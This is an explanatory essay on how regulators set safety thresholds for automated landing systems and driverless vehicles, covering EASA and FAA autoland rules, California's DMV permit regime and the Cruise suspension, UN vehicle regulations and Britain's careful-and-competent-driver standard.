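A fail-passive system disconnects after a fault and leaves the aircraft steady so that a pilot can take over. The decision height is the height at which the pilots must see enough to land or else climb away. Below that height, EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) and the provisions that follow it allow a fail-passive system to lose the ability to land in no more than one in a thousand approaches. That rate would be far too high if the pilots could see nothing when they took over.

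A fail-operational system can complete the landing after a first fault. The Trident had three separate channels, so the system could disconnect one that disagreed with the other two and continue. *Progress in the use of automatic flight controls in safety critical applications* (Howard, 1980) reported that most automatic flight control systems then in use had enough redundancy to survive at least one failure. EASA requires the remaining equipment to work as a fail-passive system after the first fault. Total loss of the system must be "extremely remote" below the alert height, which is the height below which the aircraft continues its landing despite a first fault.

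For a fail-operational system, the FAA calculates the risk of failure only during the descent from 200 feet to touchdown, which takes about twenty seconds. A channel that breaks down once in 10,000 hours has roughly a one-in-two-million chance of failing in that time, and two out of three independent channels would fail in the same twenty seconds about once in a trillion landings. The risk is higher if a channel has already failed unnoticed on an earlier flight, so the FAA makes applicants include hidden faults that exist before the twenty seconds begin. It is also higher if the channels share a weakness, as separately written versions of a program often do, and EASA asks for special precautions against redundant parts disconnecting simultaneously.

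Below the alert height, the FAA requires the system to suppress any warning that it has lost its backup. The aircraft can still land itself, and an alarm seconds before touchdown might prompt a pilot to take over from equipment that is working. The arrangement still depends on pilots to supervise, and they do get a warning if the whole system fails.

An automatic landing system may safely abandon an approach far more often than it may miss the runway, because the aircraft can climb away and try again if it has enough fuel. In flight tests of about 100 approaches, the FAA wants at least 95% of those that get below 500 feet to end in a landing. A system may therefore abandon one in twenty of these approaches, but it may land beyond any given edge of the box only once in a million landings, a ratio of 50,000 to one.

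### Approval of the airline, the crew and the runway

Certifying an aircraft doesn't by itself give anyone permission to land it in fog. The FAA's sample wording for the flight manual includes this caveat, and a separate circular, AC 120-118, covers permission to operate. The airline needs approval for its procedures, the pilots need training, and the airport needs suitable lights and a guidance beam that is accurate enough. At some airports with difficult terrain before the runway, the FAA considers special evaluations of the aircraft type appropriate. It also advises manufacturers to display "LAND 3" in the cockpit rather than "CAT III", the official name for landings in the lowest visibility, because the aircraft may be ready when the crew, the airline or the runway isn't eligible.

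An aircraft can lose its permission to land automatically during a flight without any decision by a regulator. The FAA wants the crew to be able to see which parts of the landing system have failed, both before departure and in flight, because a failure may force them to divert to an airport with better weather. A change in the approval criteria has less effect than a failure. When the FAA replaced its older circulars with AC 20-191, existing approvals stayed valid, and manufacturers could keep installing the approved systems in new aircraft.

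Airlines with low-visibility approval must also keep monitoring their automatic landings and record the unsuccessful ones. This can reveal a faulty aircraft or a bad beam at one airport fairly quickly, although no airline makes enough automatic landings to confirm a rate of one in a million. However, *Aircraft system safety* found in 2006 that while airlines and aircraft manufacturers had many ways of sharing failure data, no similar system passed the data on to the suppliers who had designed the failed equipment. Safety analyses could therefore keep using component failure rates that experience had already contradicted.

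### The pilots stay

The permission covers a few minutes of flight. The FAA requires applicants to show that the pilot can disconnect the autopilot at will and either land or climb away, and that climbing away never takes exceptional skill. In the thickest fog there may be no decision height, and the pilots may see almost nothing before touchdown, so they supervise by watching their instruments. The equipment controls the aircraft, but the permission still depends on a competent pilot supervising it.

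Pilots also do a great deal that a landing test doesn't measure. Most research on pilots looks at their rare errors, according to Jon Holbrook, a NASA cognitive scientist whose work is described in The Air Current. Holbrook cited safety audits in which airline pilots dealt with aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. That extrapolates to more than 157,000 interventions for every serious accident to which pilot error contributes. Many of those malfunctions would presumably have been harmless without intervention, so the ratio doesn't measure how many accidents pilots prevented. Still, a developer who wants to remove the pilots has to find another way to handle malfunctions as well as landings.

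EASA has looked at a smaller step, in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other rests. A research project for the agency concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls in today's cockpits. The lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill, and would have no second person to check their actions. The required standard, no less safe than current practice, was much like the Air Registration Board's. Engineers can measure and simulate where an aircraft touches down, but they have no comparable measure for hours of watching over an aircraft in which almost anything might go wrong, and sixty years of successful automatic landings do little to provide one.

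Emergency autoland in small aircraft goes further, because it can land with no pilot in control. Regulators certified the first such system, Garmin's Autoland, in a single-engined Piper in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself when the pilot stops responding. Such systems can then choose a route, descend and land, and some can also inform air traffic control by radio. *C.5.9 ATM Consideration*, from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, accepts that they could bring significant safety benefits but warns that more automation can add complexity and workload.

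This system is justified by comparison with an aircraft that nobody aboard can fly. An autoland that failed one time in a hundred would be unacceptable on an airliner, but it would save nearly everyone aboard small aircraft whose only pilot had collapsed. The argument holds only if the system takes over when it is needed. The first emergency use, in December 2025, was less clear-cut. AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026), citing CBS News, describes a twin-engined King Air over Colorado whose pilots reported losing cabin pressure. The system activated itself and landed the aircraft. Loss of pressure can make pilots pass out within minutes, so there is a good case for acting early, but these pilots had been well enough to report the problem. If a system takes over from pilots who can still fly, it should be compared with their own landing and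 held to a correspondingly higher threshold.

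## California's driverless permits: miles, stages and a safety case

California requires test miles from the maker of a driverless car, rather than the probability that EASA requires from the maker of an automatic landing system. The car must drive at least 50,000 miles with a person ready to take over before the state will consider letting it drive with nobody in the driver's seat. The state sets no limit on how often the car may crash during those miles. Instead, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) relies on a safety case, ongoing incident reports and wide discretion to refuse a permit.

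The legislature added section 38750 to the Vehicle Code in 2012. Under that section, as California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for vehicle testing restates it, nobody may operate a vehicle in autonomous mode on public roads except as the section and the DMV's regulations permit. The legislature left the threshold to the DMV. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* from an earlier round of rule-making, the section requires whatever standards the department "concludes are necessary" for safe operation.

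The DMV finalised its current rules on 28 April 2026, after three rounds of public comment. They allow driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, which the state had banned. Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have kept driverless heavy trucks off the roads. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that California had lost ground to Texas and Arizona by the time the DMV had written rules for these trucks.

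### From safety driver to paying passengers

Suppose a company wants to run a ten-car taxi service in San Francisco. It first tests the cars under controlled conditions that imitate the city's streets as closely as is practical, then applies for a permit to test on public roads with a safety driver. To apply, it pays $3,600, shows that it can cover $5 million in damages and describes its safety case. The safety driver must be an employee or contractor who sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over immediately. The company may carry members of the public during these tests, but only for free.

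After 50,000 autonomous miles spread throughout its operational design domain, the company may apply to test with the driver's seat empty. It must now certify that the system is at level 4 or 5 on the industry's scale of automation, meaning the system can bring the car to a safe stop without human help. Remote staff must answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. If officials declare an area off limits during an emergency, the company has two minutes to order its cars out. It must also tell the city in writing where and when it will test, but it doesn't need the city's agreement.

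After another 50,000 miles of testing, this time driverless, the company can apply for deployment, the stage at which it can run a business. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment also requires it to certify that the cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside their domain. The DMV gives the public 30 days' notice and then decides whether it is satisfied from the testing that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". A marked-up version of the same rules, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* (2025), shows that the previous test was whether the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". The new wording allows for some remaining risk, but Covington points out that the DMV does not define "unreasonable". The European Commission defines the term by comparison with a manually driven vehicle.

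The DMV has different minimum distances for different vehicles.

| Vehicle | With a safety driver, before driverless testing | Driverless, before driverless deployment | To change an existing permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-duty | 50,000 miles | 50,000 miles | 25,000 miles |
| Heavy-duty | 500,000 miles | 500,000 miles | 250,000 miles |
| Low-speed (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |

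A truck maker may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles required at each stage in other states, if it files the same reports and the conditions are comparable. It must drive at least 100,000 miles per stage in California, so it needs at least a million test miles before deployment, including 200,000 in the state. Car makers get no credit for miles driven elsewhere, because their vehicles will operate on dense city streets, and the DMV considers places such as San Francisco too complex for testing in other states to be a substitute.

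Trucks must also stay off local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route between depots, warehouses or similar sites. The DMV still excludes household moves, oversize loads, bulk liquids in tankers and hazardous cargo that needs a warning placard.

### What 50,000 miles can show

According to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the DMV took the figure for cars from the test data of companies that had already received driverless testing permits, and the figure for trucks from the mileage of test fleets in other states. It reasoned that trucks drive longer routes at higher speeds. In the DMV's experience, these distances show that a company has "sufficient experience to apply".

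The 50,000 test miles show very little about safety. If the company's ten cars complete them without a crash, the zero-failure bound excludes only crash rates above about one per 16,700 miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's comparison with Waymo implies that human drivers in the same urban areas have about one crash worth reporting to the police every 250,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have about a one-in-seven chance of completing 50,000 miles without such a crash. To show that its cars crash no more often than human drivers, the company would need 750,000 miles without one.

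The first 50,000 miles are weaker evidence still, because a safety driver is there to prevent crashes. A clean record at that stage reflects both the car and the driver. The company must give the DMV its crash reports and its records of system failures and hard-braking events. The DMV then forms its own view, and it doesn't require a clean record.

The DMV says it will judge each application as a whole and not rely on the minimum mileage alone. Ten cars averaging 25 miles per hour for eight hours a day would cover that distance in 25 days. The requirement still screens out a company that has a good demonstration but can't run a fleet, and it gives the DMV some data to review. In the terms used for other regimes, it is a process threshold that includes a numerical minimum.

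A drawback of taking the number from earlier applicants is that their mileage was never shown to be enough. Those applicants presumably included Cruise, which received its driverless testing permit in 2020 and lost it in 2023.

### Fourteen topics in a safety case

Because the mileage proves so little, approval depends mostly on the safety case. The DMV asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk, and lists 14 topics the argument must cover. Some concern the system, such as its design, the changes made to the base vehicle, and how testing deals with unforeseen dangers. More concern the company, including how it maintains the fleet, guards against hackers and investigates crashes.

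Four topics arise only when the car has no driver: the operational design domain, remote operations, dealings with first responders, and misuse by passengers. Under remote operations, the company must state the average and maximum communication delay between the car and its remote assistant, and describe how it tested that the service works despite the delay. The delay matters because an assistant who sees an intersection two seconds late could give advice that is out of date.

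The DMV receives a description of the safety case and its evidence, but not all the evidence. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". A reviewer can therefore see whether the company has an argument about pedestrians at night, for example, but has to request the test results to check it. The DMV may bring in outside experts under confidentiality agreements. California still requires more than the federal government does. NHTSA has invited companies to publish safety self-assessments for nearly a decade, but Covington describes these as voluntary, mostly high-level accounts that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on.

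During the earlier rule-making, the AAA motoring clubs complained that they couldn't tell what data or criteria the DMV used to approve vehicles. The 14 topics partly address that complaint, since outsiders can now see which questions a company has to answer, though not how good the answers have to be.

### Seven changes, but not new software

A permit covers the operation that the company described. It needs a modified permit before it does any of the following:

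- change the level of automation
- drive on a new type of road
- raise the top speed by more than 15 mph
- enter a new geographic area
- change the days or hours of operation
- remove a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
- add a different make or model of vehicle

A modification requires a new description of the safety case as well as the extra miles in the table. A taxi company must drive 25,000 extra miles to add Sunday service, the same number it would need to add Los Angeles. This seems a crude measure of added risk, although it does make a company gain some experience before it expands.

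A software update requires new test miles only if the company uses it to make one of the seven changes. Under the conservative Bayesian method, by contrast, even a small doubt about an update calls for many more test miles. The company reports its software version when it applies, so that the DMV can trace a problem to a particular version. The DMV had proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to it, but dropped the idea after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and the paperwork burdensome. The DMV can still request the current safety case at any time, and it can immediately suspend a company for deploying functions that the application did not disclose.

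### Why the DMV gave up counting disengagements

For years, California required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report disengagements, which occur when the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Newspapers used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement, and companies with good figures advertised them.

The tables mostly reflected driver caution and test location rather than safety. A cautious driver takes over more often than a bold one in the same car, and a driver has more reasons to take over in central San Francisco than on a quiet suburban road. A company could therefore improve its figure by testing somewhere easy, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make the tests more dangerous.

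The DMV has now dropped the requirement because, in its words, the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The companies also wanted it dropped, and collectively opposed any expansion of the reports. Companies must instead file monthly reports of every takeover made in response to a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably. They must give the time, place and cause in language that a non-technical person can follow, and must include the failure even if a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed.

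The new measure excludes routine takeovers, but the company still decides which takeovers were routine. If a car misjudges a cyclist's speed while every component is working as designed, and the driver grabs the wheel, the company could argue that this was not a failure, because the DMV defines a failure as a "malfunction". Companies have less room for argument in two of the other new reports, which cover hard braking and each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it.

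### The Cruise suspension

A DMV permit lets a car drive itself, but a robotaxi company also needs permission to carry paying passengers from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers. The 2026 rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged. In August 2023 the commission voted, over city officials' objections, to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, kept its permission for less than three months.

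On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to clear the lane after such an impact. It then pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about seven miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

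Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said that they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned from another agency that the car had moved again. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. In January 2024, lawyers Cruise had hired to investigate reported that employees had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The employees had relied on the video and had not told the officials about the dragging.

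On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. The Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers in driverless cars, and within days Cruise halted driverless operations across the country. It then recalled 950 cars to correct the software.

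Cruise's fines were small. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted that it had filed a false report with federal investigators. Losing the permits did far more damage. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

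More test miles would probably not have prevented the injury. Cruise had announced its first million driverless miles in February 2023, twenty times the driverless distance that California now requires for cars. A fleet could drive many millions more without another vehicle throwing a pedestrian under one of its cars. The important factor was how quickly the DMV learned of the failure, and it relied on Cruise, the company with the most to lose, until another agency supplied the missing information.

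The 2026 rules give the DMV more information after a crash. Companies must send it the full crash report that they file with NHTSA, and it can suspend a permit if any submission is incorrect or misleading. It can also demand video and sensor data. Each car's recorder must store at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but that minimum would not have covered the movement that Cruise failed to describe, which happened after the collision.

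Short of suspension, the DMV can also cut the size of a fleet, shrink its area, shorten its hours or require a person in the car again. It normally gives 15 days' notice before it suspends a testing permit and 30 days before it suspends a deployment permit, but it can act immediately against an imminent hazard. To resume operating after a suspension, the company has to explain how it has dealt with the deficiencies, but it doesn't have to repeat the 50,000 miles.

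### Cars that officially need a driver

The DMV's rules cover vehicles that can drive themselves within their domain without a person's active control or monitoring, which corresponds to levels 3 to 5. A company can therefore stay outside the rules if its cars need a human to watch the road. A level 2 system may steer, brake and accelerate, but a human supervises it and the law treats it as driver assistance.

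Tesla classifies Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as driver assistance, so its customers can use it on any California street even though Tesla has not shown the DMV any test mileage or safety case for it. The distinction can look arbitrary to an onlooker, because an autonomous test car needs a permit even though it may behave the same way and also has an attentive person at the wheel. The DMV states that this person's presence doesn't change the test car's status.

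The DMV can classify a vehicle differently from its maker. Its 2026 definition includes vehicles "designed with the goal" of reaching level 3 or above, and officials may consult demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media when they classify a vehicle. Read broadly, the definition could cover cars sold with driver assistance by a company that promises the same cars will soon drive themselves. That reading would also bring a very large number of privately owned cars into a system built for test fleets, which may be a reason for the DMV to avoid it.

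At the end of 2025, Tesla held a California permit to test with a safety driver but had reported no autonomous test miles under it since 2019. On that record, it would still need to drive almost all of the 50,000 miles required for driverless testing. Its ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area kept a person in the driver's seat. In Austin, Texas, it had been carrying passengers since June 2025 with the driver's seat empty and an employee in the front passenger seat.

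### Texas and Congress

Tesla could do this in Texas because the state required no permit at the time. A 2017 law let a car drive without a human if it could obey traffic laws, met federal vehicle standards, recorded data and had insurance. In 2025 the legislature voted to require state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, and the requirement took effect in 2026. To get authorisation, a company declares that its vehicles meet the 2017 conditions and can reach a safe stop if the system fails, and it supplies a plan for the emergency services. It does not have to submit test miles or a safety case.

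Texas has in effect applied the federal model of self-certification to the act of driving. The state's motor vehicle department can restrict or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public, so nearly all the protection comes after the cars are on the road. That makes prompt and honest incident reports even more important than in California, where officials have read a safety case before the system carries paying passengers.

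Congress could replace both arrangements. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from regulating how automated vehicles perform, but the Senate never passed it. In February 2026 a House subcommittee approved a new bill of the same name that would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case.

California's rules face opposition even without a new federal law. Covington reports that the California Teamsters, a truck drivers' union, have vowed legal action, and that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn or negate the rules. It adds that federal law may already override some equipment requirements, such as the light or display that tells people in the car that the system is driving. The DMV had scaled back its proposals for that indicator and for manual override controls after manufacturers objected that vehicle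 design is for NHTSA to regulate.

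## The careful and competent human driver: UN vehicle rules and British law

California's officials ask whether a driverless car poses an "unreasonable risk" but don't define what makes a risk unreasonable. UN and British lawmakers use a careful and competent human driver as the standard (UN texts say "competent and careful"). This driver is better than average because, as the British Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains, the average includes skilled people who don't always take care and people who are drunk or distracted.

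Regulators can't compare a vehicle side by side with an actual careful and competent human driver, so they have had to define the standard in terms they can check. UN regulators first wrote it as a formula for a few motorway manoeuvres. For automated driving in general, they now ask the maker for a safety case, which an authority audits. British ministers propose to judge how the vehicle behaves, much as a driving examiner judges a learner.

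### A formula for cars that cut in

The careful and competent human driver standard appears in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the UN's vehicle standards forum. A lane-keeping system steers, accelerates and brakes until it signals the driver to take over, and it stops the car if the driver doesn't respond. It may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing streams of traffic. UNECE at first limited it to 60 km/h, but now allows up to 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes by themselves to reach a safe stopping place. The European Union intends this regulation for cars that still need a driver at times, and the European Commission's 2022 regulation for fully automated vehicles.

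The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For a car that cuts in, UNECE uses the same kind of formula as the European Commission does for driverless vehicles. It counts a collision as preventable if the time to collision is greater than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by their closing speed, v. It is counted from the moment the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking.

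If the automated car is closing on the other car at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the formula gives 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The automated car must therefore avoid a collision if the other car moves in 12 m ahead, but at 11 m a collision wouldn't by itself breach the rule. Even then, the system must not switch itself off and leave the driver to respond. At 20 m/s the critical gap is about 40 m, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

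To protect the maker from impossible cases, the duty applies only if the other car holds a steady speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the time to collision is measured. The European Commission also requires 0.72 seconds but allows 0.25 seconds instead of 0.35, so at 10 m/s a driverless vehicle's duty to avoid the collision begins at a time to collision of 1.08 seconds.

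### The reference driver

An annex to UNECE's Regulation 157 describes a simulated driver that represents a careful and competent human. The driver notices a cut-in once the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander by about that much. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, and the car starts to slow 0.75 seconds later. Braking reaches its maximum of 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) after a further 0.6 seconds.

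At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m before this driver's car starts to slow and by another 9.5 m during braking. The driver therefore needs about 21 m, or 2.1 seconds, from the first clear sign of the cut-in. In the tightest case the formula covers, the automated system detects the sideways movement for 0.72 seconds and then has another 1.18 seconds, for a total of 1.9 seconds. The simulated driver brakes harder than the formula assumes but takes longer to start braking. UNECE therefore expects automated systems to prevent some crashes that its reference driver could not.

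The annex also contains a second model, and makers may take guidance from either. The first describes a driver who does nothing until there is danger and then brakes hard. The second describes a defensive driver, who slows gently when another car looks likely to move over. A driver who anticipates avoids more collisions, so more collisions count as preventable and the standard is higher. Even for one motorway manoeuvre, "competent and careful" therefore has two numerical meanings, and the choice between them affects how safe the machine must be.

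UNECE also sets numerical limits for lane changes that an automated car makes by choice. The car may not force a car coming up behind to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap between them may never shrink below the distance the automated car covers in one second. If its sensors detect no car behind, it must assume that one is approaching from just beyond their range at 30 km/h over the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. An automated car doing 80 km/h on a road with a 130 km/h limit must therefore be able to detect cars about 113 m behind it. If its sensors have a shorter range, it must stay in its lane or speed up before changing lanes.

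These rules are precise because the operational design domain excludes most of what makes driving hard. UNECE included one pedestrian test, in case someone walks onto the motorway. The car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at up to 5 km/h, but only when the car is travelling at 60 km/h or less. Above that speed, it only needs "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision".

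A technical service, the testing body that works for the approval authority, checks the maker's safety documents and tests the system on a track and on public roads. The maker declares the countries in which it has assessed the system against local traffic law. After granting approval, the authority may inspect production, normally every two years, and may withdraw the approval if the cars no longer match the approved type.

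### A safety case in place of pass marks

The UN forum adopted a regulation for automated driving systems in general on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation, to be numbered 185, applies to cars, buses and trucks, and covers both systems that sometimes hand control back to a person and those that never do. Under the United Nations notice, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless too many countries object.

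The manufacturer must first run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards from the first design until the last vehicle is taken out of service. It must submit this system to periodic internal and external audits. It then defines the operational design domain and writes a safety case for each automated feature, supported by evidence from simulation, track tests and driving in traffic.

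Because so much of that evidence is simulated, the authority has to judge whether the simulator is reliable. Sidley notes that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or additional tests. For example, if a maker reports that its shuttle gave way correctly in a million simulated roundabouts, the authority could stage twenty of them on a track and compare the shuttle's braking with the simulator's predictions. If the two differ, the million runs are much weaker evidence.

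EASA uses test landings for the same purpose, but a vehicle authority has no one-in-a-million limit to compare the simulator's output with, so it must decide whether it finds the whole argument persuasive.

After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles. According to comments by Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, the UN text for countries without type approval calls for timely notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant ones, and periodic reports on broader trends. Each vehicle carries a recorder, and the manufacturer must update its list of hazards with what it learns.

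The drafters probably had several reasons for moving away from strict pass/fail tests. Regulation 157 covers only three critical disturbances (a car cuts in, a car cuts out, or the car in front brakes), yet it fills about a hundred pages. No committee could write a formula for every encounter in a city, and a maker could tune its software to any published list of tests. The text also had to suit countries with very different legal systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the carmakers' international association welcomed it for bridging the two UN vehicle agreements and their different certification regimes.

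This flexibility leaves it uncertain what "competent and careful" requires. A draft note in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the phrase a "general concept" and leaves the manufacturer to explain how it determines and applies it. The manufacturer may use a reference driver like the one in Regulation 157, a set of expected behaviours, or several methods together, and the draft does not presume that any one approach is better. The manufacturer therefore proposes both the standard and the way its system is measured against it. An authority can reject a poor standard, but it needs enough expertise to recognise one.

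That expertise matters beyond the authority's own borders because countries that apply the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals. The Swiss representative asked whether an authority receiving another country's approval also needs the required competencies, and the British representative answered that only the authority granting the approval does. An approval based on one authority's reading of "competent and careful" can therefore allow a vehicle onto roads in many countries. China, which isn't bound by that arrangement, told the same meeting that its national rules add more detailed provisions to the UN draft.

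Consumer Reports was responding to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), which asked for views on the draft. Consumer Reports calls the comparison with a human driver "foundational as a general concept" but insufficient without objective criteria. It worries most about the United States, where nobody approves a car before sale and a safety case could in effect become an "unreviewed self-attestation". It also wants makers to report the miles their systems drive, since a count of crashes means little without them. These objections are sound. Type approval reduces the risk of self-attestation, but the lack of objective criteria is a problem everywhere.

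The draft UN rules do not yet fully settle whom an automated vehicle must be careful towards. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user", according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The experts replied that the draft already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to return to the proposal in July.

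### Britain's self-driving test

Section 1 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a two-part test. The maker must have designed or adapted the vehicle intending a feature to let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so "safely and legally". Under the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it reaches an acceptably safe standard, and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

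A vehicle will normally go through type approval first, and British officials expect to apply the new UN regulation at that stage. The Secretary of State for Transport then decides whether to authorise the vehicle to drive itself in Great Britain, and must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. Parliament set two aims for this statement but didn't write it. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with them than without them.

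The Law Commissions, the bodies that advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, had put forward three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- overall, safer than the average human driver

A fleet could be safer overall than the average human driver and still handle some situations badly, because that standard only compares rates. Requiring a vehicle to be as safe as a human driver who does not cause an at-fault accident is far more demanding, since competent people occasionally cause accidents. Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else, and the Commissions left the choice of standard to ministers. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent driver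 standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

The Act lets ministers set a standard higher than careful and competent driving, but in June 2026 the Department for Transport proposed to set it at that level. It argued that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that the behaviours people associate with a better driver are mostly those of a careful and competent one. It also feared that adding requirements to those in the UN regulation would delay vehicles that could save lives. Some respondents thought the standard unambitious for a machine that does not get tired. Others replied that it is already above average driving and that further requirements would delay the benefits.

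### Ten behaviours

The draft statement, on which the public could comment until 9 September 2026, contains ten principles. In shortened form, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
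8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. take account of the territory where it operates

Most of these principles resemble what an examiner assesses in a learner's driving test. The sixth calls for an improvement in national road safety, which an examiner can't observe during a test. Under it, vehicles should also avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users, so a maker couldn't offset additional injuries to cyclists against fewer injuries to motorists. The principles don't cover the handover of control from a vehicle to a person, which the department intends to regulate separately.

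The department prefers behaviours partly because people find them easier to describe. In six public workshops, participants readily described a careful driver as someone who anticipates hazards and adjusts their speed to the conditions, but they rarely mentioned crash rates. Behaviours also suit the testers. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' marking framework for automated vehicles. The two agencies plan to use it first for commercial pilots of driverless services, and expect it to help with full authorisation later.

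The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering an approach to lane-keeping systems that defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for examiners at CBR, the Dutch driving-test body. The advantage over UNECE's simulated driver is that an authority can have a real person drive the same road as the machine, mark both against the same categories, and discuss the differences.

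Any driving test is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. A person who drives well for an hour has probably understood something general about traffic, and will cope with a junction that wasn't on the route. Software may drive just as smoothly for an hour and then fail at a sight that wouldn't puzzle a human. The authority therefore still needs simulation and a safety case to cover what the examiner didn't see.

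### Why ministers set no number

Some respondents wanted a target such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department refused, saying that British trials will be too small for statistically significant results in the short to medium term, that human crash rates vary between types of road, and that some police forces have had problems with their collision data. A collision rate can also be measured only after vehicles are in use, so a minister wouldn't have one when deciding on the first authorisation.

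Britain's low road death rate makes it harder to show statistically that a fleet is safe enough. Roughly five people die for every billion vehicle miles, less than half the American rate. By the zero-failure bound, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse than the average British driver, compared with 275 million in the United States. It would have to drive even further to show that it matches a careful and competent driver, who presumably kills fewer people than the average driver.

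Instead of setting a numerical threshold, the department infers that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers and road safety will improve. This is plausible but could be wrong, because a vehicle might do everything the examiner looks for and still confuse other drivers in a way that causes collisions. The Act provides a check by requiring the minister to assess the fleet's performance every year and publish a report. However, a bad result would come only after authorisation, when the public had already been exposed to the risk.

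### Waymo against the average driver

Waymo has the largest body of evidence on whether a driverless fleet can meet a human standard. The department cites the company's peer-reviewed comparison, which covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 with nobody behind the wheel. Crashes with serious injuries were 85% rarer than for human drivers. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% rarer, and those involving cyclists and motorcyclists were each 82% rarer. In the separate study of insurance claims, property damage claims were 88% lower.

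To construct the human baseline, Waymo's researchers used crash reports and mileage estimates for the areas where its cars operate. They left out freeways, which the driverless service hardly used at the time, weighted the figures towards the districts where the cars did most of their driving, and added an allowance for injury crashes that people never report to the police. The comparison would be meaningless without these steps, since a mile in central San Francisco carries far more risk than a mile on an empty rural road. But each step required a judgement by Waymo's employees. The insurance institute's study by Teoh and colleagues is therefore useful, because the institute had no stake in the answer, used a different method and also found a large reduction.

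A more serious objection is that Waymo's human baseline includes everyone who drives in those cities, drunk or sober. Alcohol plays a part in roughly three in ten American road deaths. Under the tenth British principle, human data used for comparison should represent drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, and Waymo's baseline meets none of these conditions. Drunk driving alone can't explain an 85% reduction, so the cars would probably still do better than sober drivers, though by a smaller margin, which these studies don't measure.

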